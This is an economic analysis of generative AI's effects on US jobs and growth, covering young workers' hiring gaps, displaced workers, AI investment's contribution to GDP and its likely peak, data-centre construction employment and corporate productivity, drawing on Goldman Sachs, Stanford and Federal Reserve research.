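The critics' best argument is that weak hiring hurts newcomers whatever its cause, and would hurt them most in the occupations that happen to be exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* attributes this to "cohort dynamics", meaning how people move into and out of an age group.

Suppose an accounting firm hires only 22-year-old graduates and a supermarket hires only 18-year-olds. Each employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Every year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the age group, and 25 others enter it. Then both employers cut hiring by 40% because the economy is weak. The accounting firm takes on 15 graduates instead of 25, so its young group shrinks to 90. The supermarket still has 100, because its staff who turn 22 that year were hired four years earlier. After a year the accounting firm, which is more exposed to AI, has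 10% fewer young workers than the supermarket, even though AI played no part. Experienced staff wouldn't show the same gap, because few of them are new hires.

This would explain three of the Stanford findings: the gap is concentrated among the young, it comes from hiring rather than layoffs, and it is absent among experienced workers. It should therefore be taken seriously as an alternative explanation to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, a smaller and more volatile sample. In both groups, exposed and less exposed workers start at more similar ages, so the effect in the example should be much weaker.

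Later data will provide another test. In the example, the gap starts to close after four years, when the supermarket's smaller intake of 18-year-olds reaches the 22-to-25 group. A slowdown that began in 2023 should therefore start to narrow the gap from about 2027. If the gap keeps widening well after that, cohort dynamics will be a poor explanation.

Over-hiring is easier to rule out as the main cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), a paper by Frank and colleagues, dates the decline to before the technology was widely available. The Stanford economists also see an early decline, but in their data it only reversed a pandemic gain. Young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had returned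 the exposed occupations to their old relative level by November 2022. The other 17 points came after that excess was gone.

### Education, remote work and the size of the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Adjusted for | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | Significant at the usual 5% level |
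|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | Yes |
| Remote work | −15 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | No |
| All three | −8 points | No |

The adjustment for education matters most. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remaining gap could more easily be due to chance. If something other than AI was hurting graduates, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university. If it is hurting graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They reasonably treat the two estimates as a range, though even the lower one might include the effects of other causes.

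Economists disagree more about remote work. It could reduce entry-level hiring because beginners are harder to train over video calls than beside experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler, using professional social media profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When the Stanford economists followed the same method as closely as they could with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of juniors among new hires. The difference in data most likely explains the disagreement, and neither study establishes causation.

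The gap may also be much smaller in the country as a whole, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in AI-exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey of households, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In ADP's data, the difference was 13.2 points. The survey's margin of error is wide enough that there may be no gap.

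The two sources show a similar gap in professional services, information and finance, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than less exposed ones. This may be partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights respondents.

Goldman's August result is closer to the survey. If exposure differs by about 50 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, Goldman's US slope implies a gap of a little over one point a year, or slightly more than 2 points over two years. The exposure measures differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the 19% is better read as the gap at large employers with many office jobs than as an estimate for all young Americans.

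The evidence on pay is weaker than the evidence on jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI, which fits poorly with the widening wage gap Goldman reports. Their figures leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. They also found that starting pay for older recruits rose modestly faster in exposed occupations, which could widen the gap between beginners and experienced workers without any cut in beginners' pay.

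### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If AI were keeping many graduates out of work, graduate unemployment should have risen by now. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the government's household survey for June to August 2026.

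They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who want a job but aren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduate unemployment rate but didn't reveal a significant increase in 2026. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work is more available, which is another reason to take the remote-work explanation seriously.

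This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market. It is weaker evidence against the Stanford result, because unemployment can stay flat while young people end up in different and perhaps worse jobs, such as a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but now manages a shop. The household survey also interviews few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest increase in their unemployment.

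AI is probably responsible for part of the gap in entry-level hiring, mainly because the losses follow automation closely and shrink steadily with workers' age. A general hiring slowdown probably explains another part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether AI is the cause, and nobody has reliably estimated how much of the gap AI explains.

### Older workers take longer to recover

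Goldman's October analysis of people who had lost a job points to a different conclusion. Pierfrancesco Mei used a supplement to the household survey, conducted every two years, that covers jobs people lost involuntarily in the previous three years. In the latest supplement, 7.4 million people had lost jobs from 2023 through 2025, up from 6.3 million in the one before, according to Lichtenberg.

The survey has no question about whether AI caused a job loss, so Mei had to infer it. According to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*, Goldman built an indicator from the AI exposure of a person's occupation, the AI adoption rate in the industry and whether the employer had eliminated the position. It then labelled the top 30% as likely displaced by AI. An insurance clerk who lost a job in a merger could easily be in that group. Because Goldman fixed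 the share at 30%, the analysis can't show how many people AI has displaced.

People in this group who had lost their jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to need a second job alongside the new one.

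Goldman found no significant difference between the two groups for jobs lost before 2023, which suggests that people in these occupations didn't always take longer to find work. But white-collar hiring as a whole also weakened after 2022, so the delay could reflect a shortage of office jobs rather than AI.

The difference by age is less certain. Goldman analysed just over 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. If they were spread evenly over the decade, only about 450 of those who lost jobs in 2025 would be in the AI group, with perhaps 200 on each side of age 35. A two-week difference between groups that small could be due to chance. The people who lost jobs in 2025 had also had at most a year to find new ones, because the survey describes their situation in January 2026.

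Older workers' slower recovery does fit a wider pattern. Lichtenberg cited official figures on workers in all occupations who had lost a job they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were back in work, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over. Some of the oldest group had presumably retired.

It also fits Goldman's historical research. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an April note in which Mei and Jessica Rindels followed more than 20,000 Americans born either in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s, using records going back to 1979. They identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most in each decade and looked at what happened to people who lost jobs in them.

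Those workers took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, much as Mei later found for AI. Their earnings loss on returning to work was more than 3% larger, often because they moved to more routine jobs that required fewer skills. Over the next ten years, their real earnings grew about 5 percentage points less than those of other displaced workers and nearly 10 points less than those of people who had never been displaced. Those who lost their jobs in a recession searched for roughly three weeks longer.

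Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as other people displaced by technology. They changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work. Retraining helped too, although people who choose to retrain might have recovered well anyway. But people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 still bought homes later and accumulated less wealth than those who had never lost a job.

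### How both findings can be true

On the same day, Fortune covered the April notes by Peng and by Mei and Rindels. One article reported that young people were being hurt most by AI, and the other that they weren't the group most at risk. Both can be right because the studies cover different groups of people.

Suppose an insurer that normally hires 20 graduates a year hires none, and also lays off two clerks, aged 28 and 50. The 28-year-old finds work sooner. Mei's data would include the two clerks but not the graduates, who never had a job there to lose. Stanford's data would reflect the missing graduates as fewer young employees. Most of the people AI has affected in this example are young, but the 50-year-old may well suffer the largest individual loss.

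The younger workers in Mei's data are also a select group, because an employer had already hired them and given them some experience. Their quick return to work is weak evidence of how easily applicants with no experience can find jobs. Mei called their flexibility encouraging given the fears about recent graduates, but the survey of displaced workers leaves out graduates who can't get a first job.

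The layoff problem is probably still small in the US, since few people are losing their jobs. It would grow in a recession, when companies would dismiss experienced staff as well as hire fewer beginners. The hiring problem could grow more slowly. If tacit knowledge protects senior workers from AI, companies that stop training young people could later run short of experienced staff, because young people need a first job to acquire that knowledge.

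The historical advantage of the young may not last either. Earlier technologies mostly took over routine work, and young people moved into analytical jobs, but AI is now good at analytical work too. Goldman found that students are already choosing degrees that lead to jobs with less AI exposure and stronger growth. This should help future graduates more than people who have already graduated.

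## Whether AI investment's boost to growth is near its peak

AI may be eliminating some office jobs, but building the data centres that run it creates other jobs and adds to economic growth. Hatzius expects this boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027.

### Why the boost can fade while spending rises

AI investment adds to growth only when companies spend more than they did the year before. If they spend $500 billion on data centres two years running, the spending adds nothing to growth in the second year.

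In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) forecast that US AI investment would rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. The share would rise by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 but only 0.3 in 2028, so the boost to growth would shrink by more than half even as spending reached a record.

Subtracting one year's share from the next year's slightly understates the impulse, because the economy also grows. The table shows what Goldman's forecast would mean for an economy that produces $100 in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

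| Year | AI investment as a share of GDP | Change in share | AI investment | Contribution to growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% | | $1.80 | |
| 2027 | 2.5% | +0.7 points | $2.63 | 0.8 points |
| 2028 | 2.8% | +0.3 points | $3.09 | 0.4 points |

If the share then fell back to 2.5% in 2029, AI investment would subtract almost 0.2 points from growth. Goldman expects something like this, with AI investment's share of GDP peaking in 2028, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Flags Sharp Slowdown In US Corporate Profits*.

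The 1.8% is an estimate, because no official statistic covers AI investment. Joseph Briggs started from the $794 billion that analysts expected the American hyperscalers to spend in 2026. He subtracted what those companies were already spending in 2022, to exclude spending unrelated to AI, and added AI investment by other companies. He then used the locations of announced projects to estimate how much of the total was spent in the US. The result was $581 billion. Two cross-checks, one based on suppliers' profits and the other on official investment and trade data, gave similar totals.

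All these figures include price increases, which don't count towards real growth. Carollo and colleagues found that prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs had risen sharply. If a company pays 10% more for the same server, its capital expenditure rises without any increase in production.

### Why a $100 server adds much less than $100 to GDP

One way to calculate GDP is to add up what households, companies and the government buy, add exports and subtract imports. Suppose an American company pays $100 for a server, of which $80 covers imported parts and $20 covers work done in the US. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80, so GDP rises by $20. Statisticians subtract the $80 because the investment figure includes it even though people in other countries made the parts, so the imports themselves don't make the economy smaller.

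Imported parts make up roughly 75% of the cost of a data centre, according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. Hatzius said that much of the AI investment in the US adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Those countries make many of the chips, but Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that American server imports almost doubled in value in the first three quarters of 2025 and came mostly from Mexico and Vietnam.

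Official statistics also undercount the chips themselves. Carpinelli and colleagues, who work at Italy's central bank, suggest that statisticians may record some AI servers as materials a company uses up rather than as lasting assets. Suppose statisticians miss $15 of the $100 server this way but still subtract all $80 of imports. Measured GDP then rises by only $5, although Americans produced $20 more. The accounts may also miss part of what American chip designers such as Nvidia earn when factories abroad make their products. That income should count as an American export.

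Goldman therefore gives two estimates of AI's contribution to growth. The "measured" one appears in official GDP, and the "true" one corrects for the undercounting. The true figure matters more for jobs and incomes, but investors and the Federal Reserve see the measured one first.

Imports also make the contribution swing from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computer equipment. In the last quarter of 2025, the investment contributed about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the next quarter, the contribution after imports was 0.73 points, or about a third of all growth. A single quarter is therefore poor evidence on whether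 the boost has peaked.

### Goldman's estimates from 2025 to 2027

Goldman's yearly estimates of AI investment's contribution to US growth have risen, at least on the "true" measure.

| When Goldman published | Period covered | True contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Yearly average since 2022 | about 0.3 points | about 0.1 points |
| Early 2026 | 2025 | | "basically zero" |
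| May 2026 | 2026 | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The first row comes from Fortune (2025) and the last from CNA. Elsie Peng made the May estimate. In September, Goldman Sachs still put the measured contribution at about 0.1 points. The November estimate also corrects for exports of chip-related intellectual property, according to Business Today, so it includes some of what American chip designers earn from data centres in other countries.

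The "basically zero" estimate for 2025 is probably a little too low. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the measured contribution for that year at 0.4 points and the true one at 0.6. According to Morningstar, the zero estimate leaves out buildings, equipment other than computers, and AI services that the national accounts treat as investment. Carpinelli and colleagues also found that technology investment, after subtracting imports, provided around 20% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025.

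Both of those estimates, by contrast, are probably too high, because they include at least some technology spending that would have happened without AI. Other estimates are much larger. A St. Louis Fed analysis attributed about 39% of growth in the same nine months to AI-related spending, though one of its authors told ColoradoBiz that this was probably the maximum. James Knightley of the bank ING calculated that technology investment equalled half of the growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, before subtracting imports. Because his figure includes imports, it is a fair measure of how much companies are buying but a poor measure of how much more Americans are producing.

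Goldman expects annual spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to rise by almost $500 billion during 2027, or about 1.4% of GDP, but this would add only 0.2 percentage points to official GDP growth. AI would still account for more than half of the 8% growth that Goldman forecasts for business investment.

### Whether a larger boost in 2027 fits with an early peak

Goldman expects AI investment to add more to growth in 2027 than in 2026, but it also expects the boost to peak by early 2027. Both can happen because each annual figure is an average over four quarters. In a hypothetical example, AI investment could add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 points to annualised growth in the four quarters of 2026, then 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 points in 2027. The averages would match Goldman's estimates of 0.3 points for 2026 and 0.6 for 2027, but the boost would peak in the first quarter of 2027 and shrink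 for the rest of the year.

Goldman's actual forecast has a similar shape, with the increase in spending concentrated in the first half of 2027, according to Business Today. Annualised AI spending was about $650 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman expects more than $900 billion by the end of the year, an increase of roughly $85 billion a quarter. Reaching $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027 would take an average increase of about $125 billion a quarter. If spending rose evenly, the impulse would be larger throughout 2027 than it was in 2026, and it would not peak at the start of the year.

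Part of the jump from 0.3 to 0.6 may also come from comparing an old forecast with a new one. When Peng made the estimate for 2026, Goldman expected annualised spending to reach just over $800 billion by the end of the year. It has since raised that forecast by about $100 billion, so an updated estimate for 2026 would probably be higher than 0.3.

Goldman's tracker gives some support to a peak in late 2026. In May, AI-related investment in the national accounts was 1.1% of GDP above its 2022 level, according to *AI productivity boom commences* (Llewellyn-Smith, 2026). Lichtenberg reported that by December, AI hardware investment on the tracker was 2.1% of GDP above its 2022 level. If the two figures cover the same things, the share rose by one percentage point in about seven months, faster than the 0.7 points Goldman forecast in August for all of 2027.

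The hyperscalers' plans suggest that their spending will grow more slowly and then speed up again. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the quarter before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was an increase of about $38 billion. They had spent over $515 billion since January and expected to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, which leaves at most about $225 billion for the fourth quarter. Fourth-quarter spending would therefore be at most about $15 billion higher than third-quarter spending, unless they spend more than planned.

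Microsoft's capital expenditure was below forecasts because outside suppliers delivered some computing capacity late, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. The company expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because it will receive the delayed capacity then.

On this evidence, the boost is more likely to peak in the first half of 2027 than in late 2026. By November, Goldman itself expected a peak in early 2027. But a few late deliveries could move the peak by a quarter, so the exact date matters less than Goldman's expectation that spending will rise more slowly from the second half of 2027.

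### Share prices, tax rules and interest rates

AI also affects growth through the stock market. Goldman estimates that the wealth effect's 0.4-point boost to consumer spending growth was worth about 0.25% of GDP. This is close to Peng's estimate of AI investment's true contribution in 2026 and more than twice the measured contribution. Rising share prices may therefore have added about as much to growth as AI investment has.

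The wealth effect's contribution to growth also depends on changes in share values. Suppose a household owns $100,000 of AI shares and spends an extra three cents a year for every dollar it gains. If the shares rise to $150,000, the household spends $1,500 more a year. If they stay at $150,000 the next year, it keeps spending the extra $1,500, which adds nothing further to growth. If they fall to $120,000 instead, it cuts its spending by $900.

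Hatzius expects the wealth effect to shrink over the next year even if shares do reasonably well, as Lichtenberg reported, and to shrink faster if AI shares keep falling. This part of the boost could disappear first, because share prices can fall within a week and data centres take much longer to plan and build.

Tax rules are also giving investment a temporary boost. The One Big Beautiful Bill, a tax law passed in 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits at once instead of over several years. Peng expected the law to add roughly three percentage points to business investment growth in 2026, mostly in manufacturing, transport and other industrial sectors. The rule still applies in 2027, but companies that have already raised their spending in response have no new reason to raise it again. Hatzius therefore expects investment growth to slow for reasons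 unrelated to demand for AI.

If this year's one-percentage-point rise in long-term interest rates lasts, Goldman expects it to reduce GDP by 0.6%. That would cancel out the whole true boost from AI investment in 2027, though the loss could be spread over more than one year.

AI is probably responsible for only a small part of the rise in rates. In August, Goldman economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimated that AI companies' borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). They thought this might have cut non-AI investment by $10 billion. If AI borrowing explained only 0.05 points of the one-point rise, it would account for a loss of about 0.03% of GDP. This comparison is rough because the hyperscalers have borrowed more since August and Hatzius was describing rates across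 many countries.

Morningstar also objects that if the Federal Reserve thinks the AI boom is overheating the economy, it can raise interest rates and slow other spending. The boom would then lead to higher rates rather than faster growth, and its end would let rates fall. This is a good reason not to treat the sum of the separate effects as the growth that would be lost without AI.

### The case for a higher or later peak

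Forecasters have repeatedly expected growth in AI spending to slow sooner than it did. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts expected the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow by roughly 20%, and both times it grew by more than 50%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In December 2025 the analysts forecast $527 billion of spending in 2026, and by August they had raised that forecast by about 50%. They had also expected growth to slow to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter spending by the four largest spenders was still 84% higher than a year earlier.

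Goldman thinks analysts made the same mistake about 2027. In June, Ryan Hammond forecast that hyperscaler spending would grow about twice as fast as analysts expected, and he based this on history. Extra investment equal to 2–3% of GDP would be similar to the building of the railways and the car industry, and reaching that level would take growth of about 45%, according to Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs sees earnings growth driving S&P 500 higher*. But Briggs put the peaks of earlier technology booms at anywhere from 2% to 5% of GDP, a range so wide that AI investment could stop growing now or more than double.

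Companies' plans are stronger evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, compared with about $200 billion in 2026. It has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to UDN. SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Together, the two companies would add almost $300 billion. Goldman's November outlook projects that AI investment worldwide will rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, so the bank already assumes much of this increase.

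If AI investment in 2027 is higher than forecast, its boost to growth would peak higher but not necessarily later, because 2028 would need a larger increase to exceed it. Goldman's August forecast puts AI investment at 2.8% of GDP in 2028, but the share would have to reach 3.2% to rise as much as it does in 2027. If analysts have underestimated 2027 again and the share reaches 3.0% that year, it would have to reach 4.2% in 2028 to match that increase.

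The peak would come later only if spending accelerated for another year or slipped from one year into the next. Supply problems could delay some spending. Oracle's plans are evidence against a later peak, since it expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

In August Briggs also checked early signals, including imports of chip-making equipment into Taiwan and South Korea, memory chip prices and the cost of renting AI processors. All were near the top of their range since 2022, which made a slowdown in the following months unlikely. Such signals are little help in forecasting as far ahead as 2028.

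Growth could also come from using the data centres rather than building them. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of Nvidia processors costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and that cloud companies charge $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one. They conclude that selling computing services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment does. Consumer subscriptions and exports count towards GDP directly, as does computing that AI companies buy to develop new models. But if an insurer rents the rack to process claims, the rent is a business cost, and GDP rises only if the insurer produces more.

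Their calculation is optimistic because it assumes that companies rent out every rack all year at current prices. It also assumes that a large share of the services goes to final users, which nobody has measured. Still, it is the best reason to think AI's total contribution to growth could keep rising after the investment impulse peaks.

In a commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment firm predicted US growth of 3% in 2027, partly because it thought AI investment was still at an early stage. Goldman's 0.6 points would be only a fifth of that, so the forecast also depends on strong growth from other sources.

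### What could make spending fall sharply

The biggest threat to the boost is that the hyperscalers now depend on outside funding. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash flow. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together were $45.2 billion short after investment in the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, Finance.ua reported, citing the Financial Times.

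A company can ignore nervous investors for a while if it pays for data centres out of profits, but not if it has to borrow or issue shares. In December 2025 Goldman thought investors' appetite or supply bottlenecks were more likely than the companies' finances to limit spending. Investors have since become less patient. The four largest spenders lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more.

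The survey is a better measure of mood than of what companies will do. Even a change as small as Microsoft's in October, when it lowered its spending plans by $5 billion because of late deliveries, could count as a cut. The companies can also still raise a lot of money. Five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America forecasts that hyperscalers will spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. They could cover that by borrowing less than they did in 2026, if lenders remain willing.

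Whether lenders do will depend largely on evidence that the spending is paying off. Alphabet's purchase commitments make a sudden stop in spending harder, but would also require it to keep paying for equipment after demand weakened.

Shortages of electricity and finished data centres could lower the peak and spread the spending over more years, but they are unlikely to cause a crash. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years, about as much power as 5 million American homes use. If the electricity arrives late, companies may postpone buying the chips that need it. Political resistance to data centres could have a similar effect, but Goldman said that the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections posed only limited risks to AI investment.

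If spending did fall sharply, much of the drop would be in imports rather than US GDP. When a company cancels the $100 server, imports fall by $80 and US GDP by $20. Goldman's estimates imply that if none of the increase it expects in 2027 happened, growth would be 0.6 points lower, or 0.2 points on the official measure. That wouldn't normally be enough to cause a recession. Taiwan and South Korea would lose far more relative to the size of their economies.

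Falling share prices would probably do more damage than cancelled server orders, because American households would feel them directly. Both could easily happen at once, since worries about returns would make investors sell AI shares and refuse to finance new data centres. Hatzius lists lower AI investment among the main risks to growth, according to The Tribune's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*, but still expects a "sizable" contribution in 2027.

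### What happens to data-centre construction jobs

Construction workers are the most directly exposed to a slowdown in building. In December, Goldman estimated that employment in construction exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. The figure was 212,000 when Lichtenberg reported on the tracker in June.

These numbers estimate how far employment is above a trend, so the 319,000 is not a count of workers on building sites. Suppose electrical contractors in areas with many data centres employed 100 people in 2022 and employ 115 now. If construction employment in general grew by 5% over that period, the contractors would be expected to have 105 workers without the boom, so the estimate would be 10 extra jobs. If it shrank by 5%, the estimate would be 20, even with the same 115 workers. A slump in house-building can therefore make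 the data-centre boom look bigger.

Some of the workers also moved from other projects. Rindels and Mericle found that profit margins on data-centre construction are more than twice as high as on non-tech projects, so data centres have pulled labour and equipment away from other building. When an electrician leaves an office project for a data centre, the exposed group gains a job and the rest of construction loses one, which widens the gap between them without changing total employment. The 319,000 figure therefore probably overstates how many construction jobs the boom has created.

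The construction figure and the 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI measure different things, so the difference between them, 111,000, is not the net number of jobs AI has created. The layoff figure adds up announcements since May 2023. It includes people who have since found other work and leaves out vacancies that companies never filled. The construction figure compares employment today with a trend, and it leaves out the people who make equipment for data centres, some of whom work in American factories.

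Goldman's monthly net drag is a fairer comparison, since both numbers measure gaps from a trend. Between the June and December reports, the construction estimate grew by 107,000, or roughly 18,000 a month. Goldman thinks AI is slowing hiring by less than that, 10,000 to 16,000 jobs a month. The building boom may therefore have offset most or all of AI's drag on the national payroll figures so far. The two don't cancel out for the people involved, though, because a graduate who can't find a marketing job is unlikely to become an electrician.

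This hidden support would disappear before data-centre construction fell. Employment on building sites depends on how much work is under way, so the number of new jobs depends on how fast that work is increasing. If construction levelled off, the 319,000 jobs could all survive, but the extra 18,000 a month would stop, slowing payroll growth by that amount even if AI displaced no more office workers than it does now. If construction then fell by a third, and employment fell in proportion, about 106,000 of the jobs would go.

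The turn could also come earlier for builders than for chip makers. Soto and colleagues point out that companies put up data centres before they fill them with computers, so spending on servers could keep rising in 2028 while companies start building fewer new sites. There was little sign of a slowdown in building in November 2026, when specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs even though total payrolls fell.

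Some construction workers could go back to building offices and factories, which data centres have outbid for labour. How many depends partly on interest rates, because those projects also need borrowed money. If rates fell once the AI boom cooled, other construction might employ many of them. If government deficits kept rates high, electricians and pipefitters would be looking for work at the same time as office workers displaced by AI.

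## Whether AI spending is paying off outside the technology industry

If building data centres adds less to growth from 2027, any further boost has to come from companies using AI to produce more or spend less. Torsten Slok sees no sign of this yet. In the October note where he reported "zero financial payoff" outside tech, Slok compared the "Magnificent 7", very large technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia, with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. He found that only the seven have become more productive and more profitable.

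### What Slok measured

Revenue per worker is a company's sales, adjusted for inflation, divided by its number of employees. If AI let an insurer handle the same claims with fewer clerks, its revenue per worker would rise. Lichtenberg reported that revenue per worker has risen at the seven companies and stayed flat at the rest. Between early 2023 and early 2026, profit margins, the share of revenue kept as profit, rose from around 15% to 25% at the seven and stayed at about 10% at the others, according to Fortune (2026).

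The rise at the seven companies is poor evidence that using AI is profitable, because several of them sell it. Slok (2026) writes in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that the boom is showing up in "the sellers' margins, not the buyers'". Accounting rules also raise the seven companies' combined profits for now. When Nvidia sells processors to Microsoft, it records the revenue at once, but Microsoft spreads the cost over several years.

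The other 493 companies aren't all outside tech either, since they include Oracle and many smaller technology firms. The August breakdown by industry is therefore more useful. Health care margins have halved since 2015, margins at makers of consumer staples have stayed near 6%, and Slok thinks the few real improvements look like an ordinary recovery. But some of these trends started long before ChatGPT. Tariffs and energy prices also affect margins and could easily hide a modest gain from AI.

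Slok's last measure, total factor productivity, covers the whole economy. It is the part of output that more hours and equipment can't explain, and the San Francisco Fed's version also adjusts for how hard companies are working their staff and machines. If output grows by 3%, with 2 points coming from extra hours and equipment and another half point from busier factories, productivity has grown by the remaining half a percent. Slok found no lift from AI in this measure, but it would miss part of any lift because it counts some of the output from new AI servers as coming from extra equipment.

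### Why a real gain might not show up yet

AI is still a small expense for most companies. Running AI models costs S&P 500 companies less than 0.5% of their revenue, according to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026), which summarises two Goldman reports. If a company with a 10% margin spends 0.5% of its revenue on AI and gets twice that back, its margin rises to only 10.5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Slok's figures therefore rule out a large payoff, but they can't show that there is no payoff at all.

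The median business spent $12 per employee a month on AI in July, compared with $650 among the top tenth, according to Goldman. Spending of $12 a month is unlikely to transform a company's profits. The gap supports Slok's view that heavy use is confined to a small part of the economy. However, the median had more than doubled since the start of the year, which is hard to reconcile with Slok's claim that mainstream companies are "pulling back" and treating AI as a cost to control. Some may have done so after July. Uber, for one, had already used up its annual AI budget in a single quarter, according to 龙.

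The Census Bureau's survey also suggests that it is early. Only a quarter of US establishments were using AI by December, though 28.2% expected to be using it within six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, put the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, soon after the Bureau broadened its question, so use has spread quickly. But being early is a weaker explanation for the S&P 493 than for the country as a whole, because large employers are ahead. Lichtenberg reported that over half of workplaces with more than 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while adoption has slowed at those with fewer than ten.

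Costs can also come before gains. A bank that reorganises its loan department around AI has to clean up its data, retrain its staff and run the old system alongside the new one, so it may look less productive for a year or two. Economists call this a J-curve, after a line that dips before it climbs. Slok wrote in February that AI might or might not follow such a curve, Fortune (2026) reported.

Finally, companies may not keep the money AI saves them. If every advertising agency can produce a campaign for 10% less, competition will push fees down until clients get most of the benefit. The agencies' margins would stay flat even though AI had made them more efficient.

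### What studies of productivity find

US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has been well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the national improvement, so the gains are probably weak evidence against Slok's view.

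Carollo and colleagues also think that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects eventually, partly because AI already seems to be speeding up research and development.

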